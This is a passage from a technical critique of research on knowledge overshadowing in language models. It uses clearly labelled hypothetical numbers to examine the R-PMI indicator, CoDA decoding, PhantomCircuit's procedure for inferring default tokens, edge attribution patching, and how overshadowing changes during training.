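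The bound doesn't predict a logarithmic curve either. Under the log-linear law, every doubling of P adds the same amount to R. Apart from a constant factor, the last term of the bound falls by 0.21 when m doubles from 2 to 4, but by only 0.04 when m doubles from 50 to 100.

### Computing R-PMI

The log-linear law concerns average rates. To find an overlooked cue in a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues compare the next-token distribution for the prompt X with the distribution for a contrastive prompt X′, which is X with one token masked. In their example, a model is asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning and answers "Yoshua Bengio", who is Canadian, so the suspected cue is "African".

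As they did in 2024, they first keep only the plausible candidates, here the tokens at least α = 0.01 times as probable as the top token. (This α is unrelated to the slope in the law.) The rule comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which uses it because a ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous. In one of the paper's examples, the nonsensical continuation "NetMessage" had a probability of about 3 in a billion under one model and far less under another, and the ratio alone would have ranked it above every sensible candidate.

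For each token that is plausible under both prompts, the score is

R-PMI(y) = log( p(y|X) / p(y|X′) )

A negative score means the token is more likely without the cue. The table shows a hypothetical case in which each first name is a single token and the remaining probability is spread over tokens below the cut-off. Timnit Gebru was born in Ethiopia and Moustapha Cissé in Senegal.

| Candidate | p(y\|X), with "African" | p(y\|X′), without | R-PMI | Negative part |
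|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yoshua" | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| "Geoffrey" | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| "Timnit" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0 |
| "Moustapha" | 0.10 | 0.001 | none (escape token) | none |

The negative parts add up to −1.32. "Moustapha" is an escape token because it is plausible with the cue but falls below the cut-off of 0.006 without it. Each escape token adds a reward:

log p(y|X) − min log p(y_j|X′)

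The minimum is over the tokens with a negative R-PMI, which are "Yoshua" and "Geoffrey". The lower of their probabilities without the cue is 0.05, so "Moustapha" adds log(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.69. The indicator is the sum of the negative scores and the rewards, −1.32 + 0.69 = −0.63.

### What the sign of the indicator means

According to Zhang and colleagues, a negative indicator means the model is generalising properly, and a positive one means it is overlooking the masked token. This rule would not trigger a warning for the example, although "Yoshua" is still the top candidate.

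The rule also fits badly with the reason for the reward. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues say they add the reward to show whether the escaping effect "wins over the overshadowing effect". If it does, the cue has influenced the candidates, so a positive value should mean *less* overshadowing. The published version omits this explanation but keeps the sign rule.

Reversing the rule wouldn't fix the problem. The same example shows this when we vary how much "African" affects the model. The probabilities without the cue are the same in every row. In the last row, the probabilities with the cue are 0.05 for "Yoshua", 0.01 for "Geoffrey", 0.50 for "Timnit" and 0.30 for "Moustapha".

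| Effect of "African" | Top candidate | Sum of negative scores | Reward | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Yoshua" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | "Yoshua" | −1.32 | 0.69 | −0.63 |
| Strong | "Timnit" | −4.09 | 1.79 | −2.30 |

The indicator can be negative whether or not the cue changes the top answer. When the cue has no effect on the model, which is the clearest case of overshadowing under the 2024 definition, the indicator is exactly zero, a value the rule doesn't cover. Both parts of the indicator measure an effect of the cue, but they have opposite signs, so they partly cancel out.

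The total also depends on how many names are plausible. Adding a second escape token with a probability of 0.10 to the partial case would change the indicator from −0.63 to 0.06, although "Yoshua" would still rank first. The reward can be negative, too. For example, if "Moustapha" had a probability of 0.03, it would contribute log(0.03 / 0.05) = −0.51.

A more charitable reading of the published rule is that a positive value identifies errors that are easy to correct, because the cue has already brought better answers into the plausible set. This fits Zhang and colleagues' statement that escape tokens show the potential for eliminating hallucinations. Under this reading, however, the indicator would test whether an error can be corrected, and it would miss prompts where the cue has no effect.

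### Choosing the cue and predicting errors

In practice, "African" isn't marked in advance as the cue to mask. The main experiments move through the prompt, masking one token at a time, until the indicator identifies an overshadowed one. The preprint describes this stopping rule in its main text, and the published version describes it in the appendix. Masking "machine" would also change the candidates, though that wouldn't show that the model had overlooked it, so the result could depend on which token the search reaches first.

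The appendix also tests four tools (Flair, NLTK, SpaCy and StanfordNLP) that pick out named entities, such as people and places, as candidates for masking. Llama-2-7b-chat answered between 63.7% and 67.4% of time questions correctly with these tools, 65.0% with the token-by-token search and 41.4% with ordinary decoding. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it could also mean that much of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right cue. The paper doesn't report which tokens each tool selected, so we can't tell whether they all found the same cue or whether masking different words worked about equally well.

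The published appendix and the preprint give the same accuracy figures for predicting errors. The detector scored from 19.6% on science questions to 53.3% on synthetic prompts with Llama, and from 18.1% to 51.6% with Mistral-7B. The comparison method, which asks the model whether it is confident in the answer it is about to give, scored at most 5.3%.

"Accuracy" here probably means recall, the share of errors caught. The confidence prompt scored 0.0% on a task where Llama answered 9.0% of questions correctly. A model that always claimed to be confident would catch no errors, but it would score 9.0% if accuracy meant the share of all predictions that are right. If the figures are recall, the detector catches between about a fifth and a half of the errors. A rule that always predicts an error would catch all of them, so the figures are hard to assess without a false-alarm rate, which the paper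 doesn't report. If accuracy does mean the share of all predictions that are right, the scores are poor. The detector scores 35.8% on proverb prompts, while predicting an error every time would score 71.2%, because Llama gets that share of them wrong.

### Subtracting the contrastive prompt

CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge) first finds a token to mask. It then scores each candidate that is plausible under both prompts by its R-PMI, the same subtraction as in the 2024 method. It now gives escape tokens the reward defined above. In the African researcher example, "Timnit" scores 3.00, "Moustapha" 0.69, "Yoshua" −0.41 and "Geoffrey" −0.92, so CoDA answers "Timnit".

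The result can depend heavily on the plausibility cut-off. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, ten times the value in CoDA. With that setting, "Timnit" would fall below the cut-off for the contrastive prompt and become an escape token. "Yoshua" would be the only token left with a negative R-PMI, so the score for "Timnit" would be log(0.20 / 0.60) = −1.10. "Yoshua" would keep its score of −0.41 and win, although neither distribution has changed.

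The subtraction comes from contrastive decoding, in which Li and colleagues subtract a small model's log-probabilities from a larger model's. In one variant, they replace the small model with the same large model given a shortened prompt. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to remembered answers. Its method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without a whole document or instruction c in the prompt and scores each token y by (1 + w) · logit(y|c, x) − w · logit(y|x), where x is the rest of the prompt and w sets the strength of the correction.

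### Results on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on their own time questions and synthetic prompts, and on two public datasets in which the prompt conflicts with something the model has probably memorised.

MemoTrap, by Liu and Liu, is a dataset that includes prompts requiring unusual endings to well-known sayings. One prompt contains an instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "early", followed by the opening words "Better late than". The most common output is the familiar ending, "never". Other parts of the dataset cover translating proverbs, avoiding hate speech and multiple-choice questions on the history of science.

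Longpre and colleagues built NQ-Swap, the dataset of passages with swapped names, from questions in Natural Questions (NQ). The model should answer with the new name. Zhang and colleagues kept only the sentence that contains this name.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the target exactly. "Ordinary" means greedy decoding.

| Task | Llama-2-7b-chat: ordinary → CoDA | Mistral-7B: ordinary → CoDA |
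|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 → 41.9 | 31.3 → 42.5 |
| MemoTrap, translation | 47.5 → 56.2 | 49.4 → 58.6 |
| MemoTrap, hate speech | 9.0 → 16.0 | 14.0 → 22.0 |
| MemoTrap, science | 33.4 → 38.9 | 36.7 → 43.7 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 → 26.8 | 12.6 → 27.7 |
| Time questions | 41.4 → 65.0 | 39.5 → 61.2 |
| Synthetic prompts | 20.8 → 46.8 | 21.6 → 49.5 |

CoDA had the best score in every row. The abstract reports gains of 13.1 points on MemoTrap, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 27.9 on the overshadowing data, which are the largest in each group. The average gain over the four MemoTrap tasks is about 9 points for each model. With CoDA, both models still failed on more than 70% of NQ-Swap questions.

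Another method samples several answers and has the model choose the most consistent one. It scored lower than ordinary decoding in 9 of the 14 combinations of task and model. On synthetic prompts, it reduced Llama's score from 20.8% to 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may reinforce the familiar answer, as one would expect if a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples. Asking Llama to reason step by step helped more on NQ-Swap, raising its score to 19.2%, an increase more than half as large as CoDA's.

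CoDA worked less well on synthetic prompts as P or L increased, as expected, since it can only amplify an effect the cue already has. In a check that appears in the preprint but not in the published version, it had little effect on general benchmarks, changing Llama-2-7B's scores on five of them by between −1.8 and +2.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues cite context-aware decoding but don't include it in their comparison. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it raised LLaMA-13B's score from 23.8% to 57.1% on MemoTrap and from 11.7% to 36.7% on NQ-Swap. LLaMA-13B is older and larger than the models Zhang and colleagues used, so these gains don't show that context-aware decoding is better than CoDA. The problem it solves is also easier, because the experimenter specifies which instruction or document to remove.

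The effect of model size was also mixed in Shi and colleagues' results with ordinary decoding. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. On NQ-Swap, the larger model did worse in three families, as the log-linear law would suggest. On MemoTrap, it did better in three, with GPT-Neo rising from 22.5% at 3 billion parameters to 37.1% at 20 billion. These scores count correct answers, so they don't test the law directly, but they show that larger models don't always do worse when a prompt calls for an unfamiliar answer.

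They also ran context-aware decoding on the original NQ questions. The documents for these questions contain the true answer, so a correct memory would have helped the model. LLaMA-13B still improved by 11.3 points, from 22.3% to 33.6%, compared with 25.0 points on NQ-Swap. The subtraction can therefore raise a score just by making a model rely more on the supplied text, so a gain on NQ-Swap doesn't measure how often a remembered answer was overriding the prompt.

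## Finding the default token by its average rank across altered prompts

PhantomCircuit, a framework from Huang and colleagues, searches a model for the circuit involved in an overshadowed answer, meaning the small subset of components and connections held to be responsible for it. CoDA only has to find the word to mask in a prompt, but building a circuit requires three labels for each prompt: the neglected cue (X_sub), the answer that the cue calls for (Y_sub) and the familiar answer that displaces it (Y_dom). When the facts are invented, the training data supplies these labels. For other prompts, Huang and colleagues propose inferring all three from the model's rankings. They delete the words of the prompt one at a time and take Y_dom to be the token with the best average rank across the altered prompts.

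### The procedure

1. Run the model on the subordinate prompt, P_sub, and keep the k most probable next tokens.
2. Delete one token from the prompt, run the model again and keep the k most probable tokens for the altered prompt. Repeat this for every token in the prompt.
3. For each deletion, compute the R-PMI of every candidate that appears in both lists and add up the negative values, which belong to tokens that the deletion made more likely. The deletion with the most negative sum identifies X_sub.
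4. Delete or alter the other parts of the prompt, which mostly belong to the shared background. Y_sub is the candidate from the original list whose rank improves most on average.
5. Average each candidate's rank over all the prompts with a deletion. The token with the best average is Y_dom.

Huang and colleagues give a reason for each rule. Deleting the neglected cue should expose the model's bias towards the familiar answer more than any other deletion. Deleting the background should weaken its link with Y_dom and let Y_sub rise. A token that stays near the top whichever word is deleted is the model's most consistent output, "likely reflecting the pervasive influence of dominant knowledge" associated with the background. The five steps don't test whether stored knowledge is the cause.

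The procedure simplifies the 2025 detector by Zhang and colleagues by dropping the reward for escape tokens and keeping a fixed number of candidates, instead of keeping every token at least 1% as probable as the top one. A fixed number can let in very unlikely tokens. In the "Shard Relic" prompt, for example, the top five include three tokens with probabilities of 0.56%, 0.54% and 0.05%, all of which the 1% cutoff would remove. R-PMI measures proportional change, so a token that rises from 0.05% to 0.5% adds −2.30 to the sum, over three times as much as a token that doubles from 30% to 60%.

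Neither version of the paper gives the value of k or the rank assigned to a token that drops out of the top k. The published version adds separate weights to the rules for X_sub and Y_sub. It also corrects a misprint in the formula for R-PMI. The preprint by Huang and colleagues has the same prompt in the numerator and the denominator, which would make every score zero.

### An example in which the default is "a"

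The next table uses invented numbers to show the procedure on the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is". For simplicity, the example deletes "North Korea" as a unit, skips "A", "in" and "is", and treats each name as one token. "Hyon" stands for Hyon Song-wol, the singer whom Huang and colleagues use as the right answer in their version of this prompt. Each cell gives the token's rank, with its probability in brackets.

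| Prompt | "Kim" | "a" | "Hyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 (0.30) | 2 (0.15) | 5 (0.04) |
| Without "famous" | 1 (0.28) | 2 (0.15) | 4 (0.05) |
| Without "singer" | 1 (0.60) | 2 (0.10) | 9 (0.005) |
| Without "North Korea" | 5 (0.02) | 1 (0.40) | 30 (0.0005) |
| Average rank over the three deletions | 2.33 | 1.67 | 14.33 |

The token "a" has the best average rank, so the rule selects it as the dominant output. But "a" isn't a familiar answer that training attached to North Korea. It can follow "is" in almost any English sentence, and here it would start a description such as "a woman who". We wanted the rule to find "Kim", which has a worse average rank because it depends on "North Korea", as an answer tied to the shared background should. The average therefore penalises a token for the same dependence that makes it a case of overshadowing.

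The result also depends on how many unimportant words the prompt contains. Suppose there are n deletions. Deleting "North Korea" puts "a" first and "Kim" fifth, while every other deletion leaves "Kim" first and "a" second. The average rank is then 1 + 4/n for "Kim" and 2 − 1/n for "a". The default is "a" with three deletions and "Kim" with six or more, and the two tie at five. Rewriting the prompt as "A very famous and popular singer in North Korea is" adds three words to delete and would make "Kim" the default, although the model's knowledge of North Korea is unchanged.

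The treatment of missing tokens can also change the result. If k is 3, "Kim" is missing from the list when "North Korea" is removed from the prompt. Averaging only over the lists in which a token appears gives "Kim" an average rank of 1.0, which is lower than the 1.67 for "a". Giving a missing token the rank k + 1 raises the average for "Kim" to (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2.0, so "a" again has the lowest average.

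The full procedure deletes each token in turn, including those the sentence needs grammatically. Without its last word, the prompt is "A famous singer in North Korea", and the most likely next token is probably a verb or a comma. The ranks of "Kim" and "Hyon" in that position are weak evidence of which person the model would name, yet they count towards the average as much as any others.

This weakens the rule on ordinary sentences, but it may not have affected the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried. They fine-tuned their models on statements in which the answer immediately follows the prompt, so the models were unlikely to predict an article there. No article appears in the top-five lists for the four cases they printed.

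Even on those prompts, it isn't clear what the averaging adds. By their definition, overshadowing has occurred when the model answers P_sub with Y_dom. If we already know that a prompt is overshadowed and the model uses greedy decoding, the first token of Y_dom is the token at rank 1 for the original prompt, so averaging can only confirm that token or replace it with a wrong one. Averaging could help when the model answers correctly and we want to know which default it overcame. But in that case most deletions remove unimportant words and leave the correct answer at rank 1, so the correct answer would tend to have the best average and be mislabeled as Y_dom.

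### The rule for the subordinate answer

The rule for Y_sub relies on the right answer rising in rank when the background is removed. In the example, the parts of the prompt other than "singer" are "famous" and "North Korea". Across the deletions of these two parts, "Kim" falls from rank 1 to an average of 3, "Hyon" falls from 5 to 17, and "a" rises from 2 to 1.5. The rule therefore picks "a" again, so the procedure labels "a" as both the familiar wrong answer and the right one, which no token can be.

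"Hyon" falls because the right answer depends on the background, "North Korea", as well as the cue, "singer". Thousands of people are singers, and only "North Korea" narrows them down to a few. Deleting "North Korea" weakens "Kim", as Huang and colleagues intend, but it weakens "Hyon" much more.

The assumption suits their synthetic data better. Each synthetic prompt consists of four background tokens and a one-token cue, all drawn at random, and no two groups of facts share these tokens. The cue alone therefore determines the answer, and a model could in principle recover Y_sub after losing part of the background. Their fine-tuning data is closer to ordinary language. For example, the cue "sudden impact" calls for "Temporal Anomaly" when the prompt is about the fictional "Chronos Orb", but has no particular answer when the prompt doesn't mention the Orb.

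In the published version, Huang and colleagues multiply each token's average improvement by k minus its original rank, because a token that starts near the top has little room to rise. With k = 10, a token that rises from rank 2 to rank 1 scores 8 × 1 = 8, and one that rises from rank 6 to rank 3 scores 4 × 3 = 12. Without the weight, the scores would be 1 and 3, so the weight reduces the second token's advantage from 3 times the first token's score to 1.5 times.

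When every candidate falls, the weight has the opposite of its intended effect. A token that drops two places from rank 1 scores 9 × −2 = −18, while a token that drops two places from rank 8 scores higher, at 2 × −2 = −4. Such falls are common when the deleted background was necessary for any sensible answer. In the singer example, the weight does not change which token scores highest, because it is never negative and "a" is the only one of the three tokens that rises.

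We can find "Hyon" from the table by looking at the deletion of "singer" instead. Deleting this cue should reduce the probability of the token it supports by the largest factor. The R-PMI is log(0.04 / 0.005) = 2.08 for "Hyon", 0.41 for "a" and −0.69 for "Kim". CoDA uses the same subtraction of log probabilities to choose its answer. The subtraction works here only because we already know that "singer" is the cue.

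### The rule for the neglected cue

To find the cue, the procedure adds up the negative R-PMI values for each deletion. The sum is unweighted in the preprint and in the main text of the published paper. For practical use, the published paper's appendix multiplies each token's R-PMI by the variance of that token's log-probability change across deletions. The variances for the three tokens in the example are 2.12 for "Kim", 0.34 for "a" and 3.53 for "Hyon".

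| Deleted | Token that became more likely | Unweighted sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "famous" | "Hyon" | −0.22 | −0.79 |
| "singer" | "Kim" | −0.69 | −1.47 |
| "North Korea" | "a" | −0.98 | −0.33 |

Adding the weight changes the rule's selection from "North Korea", the part of the prompt that the model relied on most, to "singer", the right cue.

Huang and colleagues say that the weight works because it amplifies the effect of Y_sub, the token most sensitive to the loss of the cue. But Y_sub becomes less likely when the cue is deleted, so its R-PMI for that deletion is positive and the rule sets it to zero, leaving no effect to amplify. The large variance of "Hyon" affects only the score of "famous", a wrong choice, which falls from −0.22 to −0.79. "Singer" wins because the probability of "Kim" varies more between deletions than that of "a". That may often be true of names and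 filler words, but it is a different explanation and would need its own test.

Another difficulty is that the procedure deletes single tokens, while the cues in the four printed cases are phrases of two or three words, such as "feedback loop". The paper doesn't explain how it gets these phrases from single-token deletions. Scoring each word separately can also understate the effect of the whole phrase, because "loop" may still convey much of the meaning when only "feedback" is deleted.

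### Why a completely ignored cue scores zero

The rule for X_sub conflicts with the 2024 definition by Zhang and colleagues, under which deleting an overshadowed cue leaves the output probabilities about the same. If the model ignores a cue completely, every R-PMI is zero, and so is the sum. The sum can never be positive, so zero is the highest possible score, but the rule picks the lowest.

The table uses the same prompt and keeps the probability of "Kim" without "singer" at 0.60. It shows how much "Kim" contributes to the unweighted score for "singer" as the cue becomes more effective. These numbers are also invented.

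| Effect of "singer" on the model | "Kim" with "singer" in the prompt | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 |
| Slight | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| Partial | 0.30 | −0.69 |
| Strong | 0.05 | −2.48 |

In the first row, the cue has no effect on the model, and almost any other word would be more likely to be selected. In the last row, the cue has lowered "Kim" to 0.05, so the model has probably avoided the error, yet the score is the most negative. The score measures a word's influence on the model, whereas overshadowing is a lack of influence.

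The 2025 detector interprets the indicator's sign in the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues read a negative indicator as evidence that the model has *not* overlooked the masked token. Huang and colleagues drop the reward, the only part of the indicator that could make it positive, and then treat the token with the most negative value as the overlooked one.

The rule is defensible for partial cases. If "singer" lowers "Kim" from 0.60 to 0.30 and "Kim" still ranks first, the model has used the cue, but not enough to change its answer. Huang and colleagues define overshadowing by the output, so this case counts as overshadowing, and deleting "singer" exposes the bias as they intend. They also start from prompts that the model is known to get wrong, which excludes most cases like the last row. But the rule still favours cues that the model partly uses over cues that it ignores, and words such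 as "North Korea" compete with both kinds of cue.

Choosing the score closest to zero wouldn't help, because redundant words also score near zero. Deleting a word can show that it made no difference to the model, but the experimenter needs facts from outside the test to judge whether it *should* have.

### Possible repairs

Huang and colleagues don't compare their average with any other way of finding Y_dom. In the invented example, some simple changes would work and others wouldn't.

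If we remove function words such as "a" and "the" from the candidates, "Kim" has the best remaining average, 2.33 compared with 14.33 for "Hyon". The filter should apply only to candidate answers, not to the words of the prompt. Huang and colleagues report that OLMo-7B-Instruct completes "The name of this scientist who is not famous for theory of relativity is" with "Albert". The neglected cue there is "not", which is on many standard lists of function words, so a procedure that never deleted those words from the prompt would miss it. The filter also wouldn't remove ordinary words such as "known" or "one" from the candidates, though they can start a description just as "a" can.

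Medians also give the expected result, with a median rank of 1 for "Kim", 2 for "a" and 9 for "Hyon". The one deletion that pushes "Kim" down to rank 5 doesn't affect its median. But most words in a long prompt have little effect on the answer, so any token that ranks first for the original prompt will tend to have a median rank of 1, whether it is a familiar error or the correct answer.

Log-probabilities keep the size of the gaps between tokens, which ranks discard, but averaging them still makes "a" the default. Over the three deletions, the mean log-probability is −1.71 for "a" and −1.90 for "Kim". Averaging the plain probabilities reverses the order, with 0.30 for "Kim" and 0.22 for "a". The order changes because "Kim" falls to 0.02 in one prompt, which greatly lowers its mean log-probability, but reaches 0.60 in another, which raises its plain average. In their preprint, Huang and colleagues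 mention the largest increase in log-probability as an alternative to rank for Y_sub. This makes no difference in the example, because "a" is again the only one of the three tokens that gains when the background is removed.

Scoring whole answers would distinguish answers that share a first token, which no method that scores single tokens can do. "Albert" could begin either "Albert Einstein" or "Albert Szent-Györgyi". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If "Kim" has a probability of 0.30, "Jong" follows it with a probability of 0.5, and "Un" follows with 0.8, then "Kim Jong Un" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. The remaining 0.18 of the probability of "Kim" belongs to other continuations. Scoring whole answers takes more computation and introduces a bias against long answers, because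 every extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. The experimenter also has to decide which wordings count as the same answer.

An experimenter who knows the cue can find the default more directly by deleting only the cue and taking the most likely whole answer to the remaining prompt. That answer fits the 2024 definition of the default, and it doesn't depend on the deletions of "famous" and "North Korea". This method still requires identifying the cue, and the sum of negative R-PMI values is an unreliable way to do that, for the reasons above.

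### Why persistence doesn't show an error

Even if all these repairs worked and the procedure always returned the answer that best survives deletions, that answer could be correct. In "The capital of France, a country in Europe, is", a model should still rank "Paris" first if "a", "country", "in" or "Europe" is deleted. It may well do so without "capital", too, since Paris is the French city that writers mention most. Only deleting "France" is likely to move it from first place. The average rank of "Paris" would therefore be close to 1, and the procedure would label it Y_dom, the familiar answer that is suppressing the right one.

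The procedure assigns an X_sub, a Y_dom and a Y_sub to every prompt, even when nothing is wrong, because some deletion always has the lowest sum, some token always has the best average, and some token always improves most (or falls least). For the question about France, Y_sub could be any other token on the list. The next stage of PhantomCircuit adjusts the circuit until it scores Y_sub above Y_dom, so in this case it would push the circuit to replace "Paris" with a wrong answer.

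It can be hard to tell whether an answer is wrong. In one example from the paper, the prompt asks for the old country of a famous scientist who is not known for relativity, and OLMo-7B-Instruct answers "Germany". Huang and colleagues infer that the answer still refers to Albert Einstein, which is plausible because the model answers "Albert" to a related prompt. But "Germany" would also be correct for Max Planck, who is famous for quantum theory. Because the prompt doesn't identify a scientist, we can't tell whether "Germany" is an error, no matter how many deletions leave the answer unchanged.

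Showing that a persistent answer is a case of overshadowing requires knowing that it is wrong for the full prompt and right for the familiar version. It also requires evidence, from counts in the training text or from controlled fine-tuning data, that training tied the answer to the shared background more strongly than it tied the alternative.

The model must also have been able to give the right answer. Simhi and colleagues ensure this by starting with questions the model has already answered correctly, then changing the prompt by adding, for example, deliberate typos, personas, or a story about two students preparing for a general knowledge test. The average-rank procedure has no step to check that the model knows the right answer.

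In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) focus on the difference between missing knowledge and failing to use it. They call a mismatch between the answer that a prompt supports and the answer that prominent associations in the model favour "inference misalignment". In their mathematical model, an imbalance in the training data can make a shortcut stronger than the path that respects the constraint in the prompt. The mathematical model predicts two kinds of failure, one in telling entities apart and one in choosing an action, and they built a set of controlled questions, TrapQA, to look for them. They conclude that missing knowledge alone doesn't explain some of the errors. This supports the general idea behind overshadowing, but their conclusion relies on the controlled design of the questions, and a ranking of tokens for an arbitrary prompt has no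 such controls.

Finally, a token can persist for reasons unrelated to a stored fact about the background, for instance because it is common in any text or because the model is copying it from the prompt.

### No reported accuracy

Huang and colleagues call precise identification of the neglected cue a critical precursor to the rest of their method, but they don't report how often any of the three rules is right. They could have measured this with their own data, which consists of about a million tokens of statements about fictional devices and creatures. They generated the statements with Qwen-Long, a model from Alibaba, and checked them by hand. The correct X_sub, Y_sub and Y_dom are known for every group, so they could have counted how often the procedure returned each one. Comparing these results with those from simply taking the top-ranked token would have shown whether the averaging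 helps.

Instead, they report a few successes. They randomly chose some subordinate prompts that a fine-tuned Pythia model with 410 million parameters got wrong, applied the rules, and then built the circuits. They print four of these cases but don't say how many prompts they tried or how often the identification failed.

In the preprint, Huang and colleagues said they planned to improve the precision of this automated step. They dropped it from the list of limitations in the published paper, but they still report no measurement of it. Their test on ordinary language doesn't measure it either. For "The name of this North Korean singer is", they supplied "singer", "Hyon Song-wol" and "Kim Jong Un" themselves, along with "politician" as the familiar cue, so the procedure didn't have to find any of them.

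## Tracing the override through circuits during training

PhantomCircuit uses the labels from the previous step to look for the parts of the model that produce or prevent the familiar answer. Huang and colleagues used it to follow small models through training, recording the overshadowing rate and the components that responded to the cue. They also used it to try to correct individual errors by removing connections from the model.

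### Scoring the connections in a model

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately. PhantomCircuit treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the input embeddings, heads, MLPs and output logits. An edge joins two nodes when the output of one feeds into the other. A circuit is a small subset of these edges.

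To find the edges that matter, one runs the model on two prompts. The clean prompt is the subordinate prompt, such as "A famous singer in North Korea is". The corrupt prompt has another cue in the same place. In the training study the researchers know the familiar cue and can use that. When they correct errors, they use the word "something" instead, which would give "A famous something in North Korea is". The outcome they measure is the lead of the right answer over the familiar one:

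M = logit(Y_sub) − logit(Y_dom)

Activation patching tests an edge directly. The experimenter runs the clean prompt, replaces the values that one edge carries (its activations) with those from the corrupt run, and records how far M changes. If M drops sharply, the edge was carrying information that helped Y_sub. The drawback is the number of runs, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put at two per edge per example. Testing a model with 10,000 edges on 100 examples would therefore take two million runs.

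In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy replaced these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching, or EAP. It multiplies the difference in activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is the amount M would change for a small change in that activation:

S(e) ≈ (A_clean − A_corrupt) · ∂M/∂A

EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the edges, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). It also identified circuits better than ACDC, an older method that patches activations directly. Syed and colleagues call this surprising, because EAP only approximates what ACDC calculates.

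A gradient is the slope at a single point, so the estimate can fail where the response isn't a straight line. Suppose M rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays flat. The activation is 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupt run. Patching lowers M from 2 to 1, so the true effect is 1, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the slope at 3 is zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which the published version of PhantomCircuit follows, averages the slope over several points between the two runs. Here the average slope is 0.5 and the activations differ by 2, which gives the correct score of 1.

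PhantomCircuit then removes every edge whose score has an absolute value below a threshold τ, so the circuit keeps edges that strongly favour Y_dom as well as those that strongly favour Y_sub.

The formula in the paper's main text can't be exactly what the researchers ran. It uses the gradient at the node where an edge starts, so every edge leaving a given head would get the same score regardless of where it leads. The formula in the preprint's appendix uses the gradient at the receiving node, which is how EAP distinguishes between those edges.

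### Attention to the cue

An attention head assigns a weight to each token it can read, and the weights add up to 1. Huang and colleagues call a head "high-attention" if it gives the cue a weight above 0.2. Their synthetic prompts have five tokens, one of which is the cue, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the cue a weight of 0.2. A head that gives the cue 0.21 therefore counts as high-attention, though it barely favours the cue.

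The circuit's average attention to the cue was higher in epochs (passes through the data) with low overshadowing. High-attention heads appeared in the circuit as the overshadowing rate fell, and some of them disappeared when the rate rose. Huang and colleagues conclude that attention to the cue "dictates the extent" of overshadowing.

Part of this association comes from the way EAP selects edges. The two prompts differ only in the cue, so a head whose output doesn't respond to the cue has an activation difference of zero, and its edges score zero. The circuit will therefore tend to contain heads that read the cue. The change in the number of such heads during training is still informative. But an attention weight only measures where a head reads, so a head can give the cue a weight of 0.9 and pass on little that affects the answer.

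Huang and colleagues use the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, to see where in the model the right answer moves ahead. It takes the model's internal state after an intermediate layer and applies the final step that normally converts the last layer's state into logits. This ranks tokens as if the remaining layers didn't exist. The rankings can be misleading in early layers because training fits the final step only to the last layer's state.

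In the example they show, which comes from one epoch and a circuit of 400 edges, Y_sub overtakes Y_dom at layer 5, where the head a5.h1 attends strongly to the cue. On their account, a5.h1's focus on the cue comes through the layer 4 MLP, and the head sends information on to the layer 5 MLP (m5). This raises Y_sub's logit and slows the growth of Y_dom's.

The coincidence makes a5.h1 a plausible cause, but layer 5 has other heads too. One could test this by replacing the output of a5.h1 with its value from the corrupt prompt and checking whether Y_sub still overtakes Y_dom. EAP scores estimate the effect of such replacements, but the preprint doesn't report performing this one.

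The route from a5.h1 to m5 is also doubtful. In Pythia, the family of models used here, the heads and the MLP of a layer process the same input in parallel, so an MLP can't receive the output of a head in its own layer. The route is possible only if the paper numbers heads and MLPs differently.

### How the overshadowing rate changes during training

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on random token sequences. Each group had P dominant statements and one exception, with P set to 5, 25 or 100. The datasets had 0.26, 2.6 or 26 million tokens.

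The relative overshadowing rate often came close to 100% early in training and later fell to zero.

| Change | Onset of overshadowing | Recovery | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher P | Earlier | Faster | 70M parameters, 2.6M tokens |
| Larger model | Earlier | Faster | P = 5, 2.6M tokens |
| Larger dataset | Earlier | Slower | P = 5, 70M parameters |

The first row seems to conflict with the log-linear law, in which a higher P means more overshadowing. But this experiment changes something else along with P. Each statement has six tokens, so a group with P = 5 takes 36 tokens, and 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 groups, each with one exception to learn. With P = 100 a group takes 606 tokens, and the same dataset has only about 4,300 exceptions. Huang and colleagues themselves attribute the faster recovery to this. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of exceptions fixed when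 they raised P, so their result is the better guide to the effect of P alone. (At this size some groups must share tokens, although the preprint describes them as separate, since Pythia's vocabulary has only about 50,000.)

Dataset size affects the onset of overshadowing partly because onset is measured in epochs. If a batch holds 16 statements, one epoch involves about 2,700 weight updates with the smallest dataset and 270,000 with the largest. Overshadowing would begin in an earlier epoch with the larger dataset even if it took the same number of updates.

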